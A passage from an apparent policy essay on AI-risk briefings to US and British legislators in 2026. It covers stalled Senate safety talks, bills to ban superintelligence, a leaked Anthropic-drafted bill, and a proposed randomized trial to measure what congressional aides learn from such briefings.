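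The bill's text also showed little influence from Coxon's warning about a race to build models that improve themselves. Cruz described the bill as dealing with catastrophic biological or nuclear risks. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that the commerce secretary would be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and to send in government auditors. Negotiators were also discussing a role for the courts when the government wanted to block a model, and a bar on states enforcing some of their own AI laws. Republicans had argued for overriding state laws at a House hearing a year earlier, so a whistleblower's influence isn't needed to explain that provision.

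By 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar acknowledged that their talks were at a standstill, and Cruz said he was "frustrated" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). President Trump had said on 14 September that the government already had adequate powers, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while he remained opposed. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senator John Kennedy sought a narrower measure, a "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections.

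More information would not have removed most of these obstacles. Irwin counted about eight weeks of Senate sessions left in the year and six in the House, which members also needed for a budget bill, the Iran war and their own campaigns. The senators had too little time to settle their disagreements. After the elections, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found AI bills still waiting in committee and members talking about what the next Congress would do in January. Senator Sanders said his colleagues were "beginning to wake up", which is a claim about their attention. If we judged the autumn's briefings only by the laws they produced, we would call them all failures and overlook whatever members had learned that they could use in January.

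### The bills to ban superintelligence

Bills to ban superintelligence appeared in the United States and Britain within days of each other. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, linked the bills to growing fears that AI systems would escape human control. Campaigners had been briefing legislators in both countries, so their briefings are an obvious possible cause.

In the American case, Sanders's private Senate briefing can't explain the bill, because Irwin had reported twelve days before the briefing that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced it. Irwin also traced one of Sanders's calls for a ban to two public pieces about the Hugging Face breach, one by Ajeya Cotra and one by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Those pieces probably strengthened a view Sanders already held, since he had appeared with Max Tegmark at a discussion in April. Irwin didn't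 expect the bill to advance.

The British bill is harder to explain. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September. According to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026), it would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligent AI. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement through Britain's G20 presidency. ControlAI, which had been briefing British parliamentarians for almost two years, published the letter.

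ControlAI's role in the letter is therefore fairly clear, but how much it persuaded the signatories is as uncertain as it was with its earlier statement. The letter asks for a ban and the earlier statement did not, so people who signed both went further the second time. A researcher could identify them by comparing the two lists of names, then ask them why. Former ministers are also freer than serving ones to sign such a letter.

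Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. It is a good way to get attention, but hardly any bill introduced this way becomes law without the government's help. The government said a ban was not the right approach. This doesn't show ministers were badly informed, since they could ask the AI Security Institute, which knows far more about frontier models than most of the signatories. Ministers may have doubted that anyone could define superintelligence in law, feared that developers would leave Britain, or disagreed about the danger.

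The "Manchester Compact" that Burnham proposed in November resembles the letter's other request, though it is not a ban, and ControlAI could reasonably mention it. But a prime minister who was worried about AI and about to chair the G20 might have thought of it without a letter.

### The bill Anthropic wrote

Those who inform legislators about AI risk sometimes also supply draft legislation. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that Politico had published a confidential AI bill on 16 October that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would not have required evaluators to have a licence, would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would have overridden some state laws.

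Two of these features, the role for courts and the limit on state laws, look like what Rozen had described in the Senate talks a month earlier. The senators may have borrowed from Anthropic, Anthropic may have borrowed from the senators after commenting on their draft, or both may have taken the ideas from somewhere else. Similar wording can't establish which of these happened, but dated drafts could, or a drafter willing to say where a clause came from.

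Legal text drafted by an interested party can still serve the public. In Idaho, the head of a trade association for bail insurers helped draft and amend the law on pretrial software. His members stood to lose business if judges used such software, but the public gained a right to inspect it. Anthropic's draft poses a problem because the company had also been briefing Congress in private about what its models could do. An aide who relied on Anthropic for both the draft and the briefings would have had no independent way to notice what the draft left out.

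Publication quickly led Anthropic to say that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. No one can trace a change of text so clearly to any of the briefings in these cases. An office that receives a company's draft could get some of the same benefit by showing it to two critics before using it.

### A practical way to measure learning

A legislature could run a trial to find out whether its briefings teach anything, without waiting for a law to pass. The Government Accountability Office's AI seminars drew enough congressional staff in 2022 for such a trial. An office that neither gives the briefings nor wants a particular bill should run it.

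1. Write about eight questions before the briefer prepares, and don't show them to him. Ask, for example, what investigators of the Hugging Face breach could verify for themselves, and which words in a pending bill decide whether it covers a model that a company uses only internally. Include a popular error, such as the claim that the NSA confirmed a break-in to its classified systems, and a question to which the right answer is that nobody knows.
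2. Test everyone at the start. Prepare two versions of equal difficulty and give each person a different one later, because people learn from the test itself.
3. Draw lots to decide who attends in the first week and who attends in the fourth. Everybody gets the briefing, so nobody loses much by waiting.
4. Test both groups again in the third week. Any news will have reached both, so a difference between them should come from the briefing.
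5. Have somebody mark the answers without knowing who had attended.
6. Six weeks after each briefing, ask the aide to explain the issue to a colleague for five minutes without notes, including the best argument against her own member's position.
7. Publish the questions, the average scores and the number of people who declined to take part, but no names.

Zelizer's results suggest changing the third step to draw lots for whole offices, or for groups of offices that work closely together. Aides who share a room will tell each other what they heard, which would make the briefing look less effective than it was. Drawing lots by office or group reduces this problem but requires more participants.

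The trial should focus on knowledge because changes of position are much harder to detect. Suppose 30 per cent of aides can explain a bill's scope without the briefing and 60 per cent can with it. A trial with about 40 aides in each group would have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A researcher studying a single bill would need more than 500 legislators in each group to detect an effect on cosponsorship as small as the one Zelizer found, and Congress has only 535 members. Zelizer detected the effect by studying 16 bills at once.

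Members' positions on AI are also a poor measure of a briefing's quality. A fair briefing might make some members more worried about AI and others less, without changing the average. It would be better to ask members factual questions before and after the briefing, along with how confident they are in each answer. If they become more confident but aren't right more often, the briefing has made them worse at judging the next claim they hear.

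Offices should know they are taking part in a trial. Zelizer had permission from the legislature's leaders, but he did not tell the legislators he briefed that he would later examine their public positions. He kept the state anonymous, partly because opponents could use such results to attack individual members. Aides will have the same worry about test results linked to their boss, and many will refuse to take part unless the organisers promise to keep individual scores private. If participants score well in the third week but can't explain the issue six weeks after their briefing, they probably need a written page they can keep. The next trial can give one to half of them.
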